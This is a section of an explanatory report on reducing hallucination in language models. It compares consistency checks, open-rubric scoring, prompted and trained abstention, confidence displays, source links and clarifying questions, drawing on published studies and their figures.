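Search makes short factual questions much easier for models to answer. GPT-5 with search answered 95.1% of SimpleQA correctly, which leaves little room to improve because about 3% of the test's own answers are probably wrong. Search also narrows the differences between models. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4% from memory and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 30.6%. On a separate set of questions with search, they scored 83.8% and 73.2%. For someone who mostly looks things up, how much a model has memorised now matters less than whether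 it reads its sources correctly.

### Asking the same question several times

A consistency check compares a model's answers to the same question asked several times, so it needs no documents. If the model has stored a fact, it gives the same answer nearly every time, because most of the probability falls on that answer. When it has to invent a fact, such as a person's birthday, the probability is spread over many dates and the answers tend to differ.

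Different answers are hard to count because a model can word the same answer in many ways. *Semantic entropy* solves this by first grouping answers that mean the same thing. If *p* is the share of answers in each group, the entropy is the sum of −*p* ln *p* over all the groups. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced the measure in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues used it in 2024 to detect invented answers.

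Suppose a model answers each of two questions five times:

| Question | Five answers | Groups | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Australia? | Canberra; It's Canberra; Canberra, in the ACT; The capital is Canberra; The city of Canberra | 5 | 0 |
| When was an obscure official born? | 4 March; March 4th; 19 July; 2 November; 30 May | 2, 1, 1, 1 | 1.33 |

Without the grouping, each question would have five different answers and the same entropy, ln 5, or about 1.61. A program that uses the grouping could answer "Canberra" to one question and "I don't know" to the one about the birthday.

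The method can't detect an error that the model repeats every time, as Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) note in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*. A model that has learned a popular misconception may repeat it in all five answers, which gives an entropy of zero. Agreement is evidence that the model isn't choosing at random, but it doesn't independently confirm the answer, because all five answers come from the same training. The method also multiplies the computing needed for each answer.

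### Changing what a test rewards

Kalai and colleagues used a simpler consistency check to find out whether test scores discourage developers from reducing hallucination. Four leading models answered all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. With the check, each model answered each question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, the program returned the first answer; otherwise it returned "I don't know".

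The first two results columns show right and wrong answers without and with the check, when the prompt didn't mention scoring. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores. The other columns show points per 100 questions when each error loses one point, with and without the check, and with and without that rule in the prompt.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Neither | Rule only | Check only | Both |
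|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 43 | 46 | 52 | 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 5 | 18 | 28 | 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 2 | 22 | 21 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 7 | 14 | 14 | 17 |

The check cut GPT-5's wrong answers by about two-thirds but lowered plain accuracy for all four models, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it.

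Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question, which they call an *open rubric*. With open rubrics, the version with the check scored higher for every model at every penalty they tried, including zero. When errors carried no penalty, abstaining had no benefit, so the model instead chose the better of its two answers, and accuracy rose by one or two points.

The penalty itself accounts for much of the result. All four models scored higher with "check only" than with "neither", so a test that penalised errors without telling the models would also favour the check. Stating the rule also allows the same model to guess in a pub quiz and hold back in a pharmacy. The models were not yet good at this, so all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 without the check. The check raised those scores too.

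The experiment cost $2,778.56, or about three cents per question for each model, including both answers and the check. That is trivial for a hospital but not for a free service that answers billions of questions. Users also rarely say how serious an error would be for them, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, so an assistant in everyday use would have to estimate the stakes itself.

### Prompting models to abstain

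Several teams have tried to make existing models abstain more often by changing the prompt. The simplest method, telling a model to reply "I don't know" if it is uncertain, has effects that vary widely between models. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tried it on PopQA, a set of questions mostly about obscure facts. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite still answered 70% of them, GPT-5 mini answered 29%, and a small Llama model answered 0.2%.

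Their own prompt asks the model to state its confidence, lists some principles of honest communication and sets a score of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining. An answer that is right with probability *p* scores 2*p* − 1 on average, so the model should answer only if *p* is above 0.7. With this prompt, GPT-5 mini answered 56% of the questions instead of 97%, and the share of its answers that were wrong fell from 53.3% to 35.5%. It was still overconfident, because at most 30% of its answers would have been wrong if it had estimated its chances correctly.

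In *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, Şenol (2026) had eleven models list the information that a question required and rate their confidence in each item. The models answered only if their average confidence was at least 0.9. On TruthfulQA, they answered 87.6% of the questions, and wrong answers fell from 13.1% to 8.9% of all questions. The method took three calls to the model instead of one.

These results are hard to compare because the models and questions differ. A useful measure is how many right answers each method lost for every wrong answer it avoided. The last column shows what this ratio would have been if the model had declined questions at random.

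| Method | Right answers lost per 100 questions | Wrong answers avoided per 100 | Lost per error avoided | At random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-answer check (GPT-5, SimpleQA) | 7 | 30 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| Permission to say "I don't know" (GPT-5 mini, PopQA) | 23 | 45 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Confidence, payoffs and principles (GPT-5 mini, PopQA) | 9 | 32 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Self-questioning (eleven models, TruthfulQA) | 8 | 4 | 2.0 | 6.6 |

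All four methods beat random abstention, so they picked out the riskier questions. But self-questioning lost two right answers for every error it prevented, and Şenol classes about 69% of the abstentions as lost value. That trade is worthwhile only if an error does more than twice as much harm as a right answer does good. The models already got 87% of these questions right, so even well-aimed abstentions often fell on questions they would have answered correctly. Other methods will have the same problem as models improve, unless the models also get better at spotting their own mistakes.

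### Training models to abstain

Training might work better than prompting, but results from small trials are mixed. Terven and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-14B, a Chinese model with 14 billion parameters, with a reward that penalised errors and allowed abstention. Twelve runs produced no consistent gain.

Training a separate checker to predict whether each answer was right, without changing the model itself, worked better than filtering answers by the model's own confidence. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the checker raised the share of questions answered from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered the share of those answers that were wrong from 23.0% to 14.5%. On a second set of questions, the checker again beat the filter but scored worse than abstaining every time. Its ability to predict when the model was right didn't carry over reliably from one kind of question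 to another.

Each reinforcement learning run used only 504 questions on a single small machine, so the failure is weak evidence about what a large company can do. In April 2026, a version of Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis' obscure questions, at 17% of the questions it didn't answer correctly. Two Gemini 4 models later lowered the record to 4%. Developers can evidently produce models that seldom guess on this kind of test, though the scores don't show how.

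Tests of abstention can also mislead if they rely on made-up subjects. Fan and colleagues asked models about invented artworks and papers and real but little-known ones. The models abstained more often on the invented works and had more trouble with the real ones. The researchers suggest that a real but obscure work leaves enough of a trace in the training data to encourage a guess, but not enough to make the guess correct.

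### Warnings, confidence and links

There is less evidence about measures aimed at readers. OpenAI's help page, *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?*, advises people to treat ChatGPT's output as a first draft, to verify quotations and data, and to open the links when accuracy matters. The advice is sensible, but a general warning can only prompt people to check, and the small warning icon in Liao and Sundar's experiment did not lower trust. In the medical study, the warning that more than halved GPT-4o's errors was given to the model rather than to readers.

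Displayed confidence is more promising because it can vary from answer to answer. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, readers judged answers more accurately when the wording matched the model's internal probability. But a displayed number is useful only to the extent that it is accurate. When Zong and colleagues asked GPT-5 mini how confident it was, its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of about 15 to 20 percentage points, depending on the prompt. An answer marked "90%" might have a 70% chance of being right.

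Links help only readers who open them. In Liao and Sundar's experiment, more than half of the participants who could check the information didn't. The participants thought they were testing a new product, so people in a hurry may check even less often. Readers who open a link still have to find the relevant passage and compare it with the claim, because the link may lead to a real article on another subject, as many did in the Deakin University test, or to one that doesn't support the claim, as in *HalluHard*.

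Checking claims takes a long time. Fan and colleagues had two postgraduate students check the claims in ten answers about research papers. The answers contained just over 120 claims, and checking them took around an hour per answer. Compulsory checking on that scale would cancel out most of the time that an assistant saves, a dilemma that Magesh and colleagues describe for lawyers. Courts already require lawyers to check their citations, but there are many recorded cases of lawyers who didn't.

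Software could do part of this work by flagging doubtful claims for a person to read. The automatic judge in *HalluHard* agreed with the two students on 88% of decisions about whether a source supported a claim, while the students agreed with each other on 92.5%. However, a reader who trusted the judge completely would miss any errors it missed, and nobody has shown that ordinary users would look at the flags.

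### Remedies for misunderstood requests

Most of these remedies are designed for false statements and do little when the model has misunderstood the request. If a parent doesn't mention that a painkiller is for a child, retrieval may find an excellent page about adults. The answer would then be accurate for an adult, cite a genuine source, and be more convincing than one given without retrieval. Su and Cardie's models asked even fewer clarifying questions when they had retrieved passages.

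A consistency check would usually miss the mistake too, because the model would probably assume an adult every time. It might catch a question that the model interprets differently from one attempt to the next, such as "Who played Annie?", which could refer to several productions. But the program would then reply "I don't know", although the model may be able to answer for every production and need only ask which one the user means.

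The trials of abstention also did not test whether models ask useful clarifying questions. Zong and colleagues treat underspecified questions as a separate problem, and every question in their tests had a verifiable answer. Kalai and colleagues note that ordinary scoring gives no credit for asking for clarification, but their own trial sorted replies into right, wrong and abstaining, so a good question could at best have counted as an abstention. A test that rewarded useful questions would need a simulated user to answer them, as the Scale AI experiments had.

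Retrieval helps when a question is based on a legal mistake. Magesh and colleagues included 22 such questions, and the tools were more accurate on them than on any other category. In one case, Lexis+ AI corrected an outdated premise and cited the amended law. Agreeing with a mistaken user contributed to at most 6% of any tool's hallucinated answers. A legal database can help correct a false claim about the law, but not one about the user's own circumstances, such as their child's age.

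Source links offer some protection, since a parent who opens the page may notice the word "adults" at the top. Checking each statement against its source would not help, because every statement would pass. The direct remedies are to train models to ask about missing details, which worked in the experiments on incomplete tasks, and to have them state their assumptions. Adding the words "for an adult" would let the parent see that the answer does not apply to a child.
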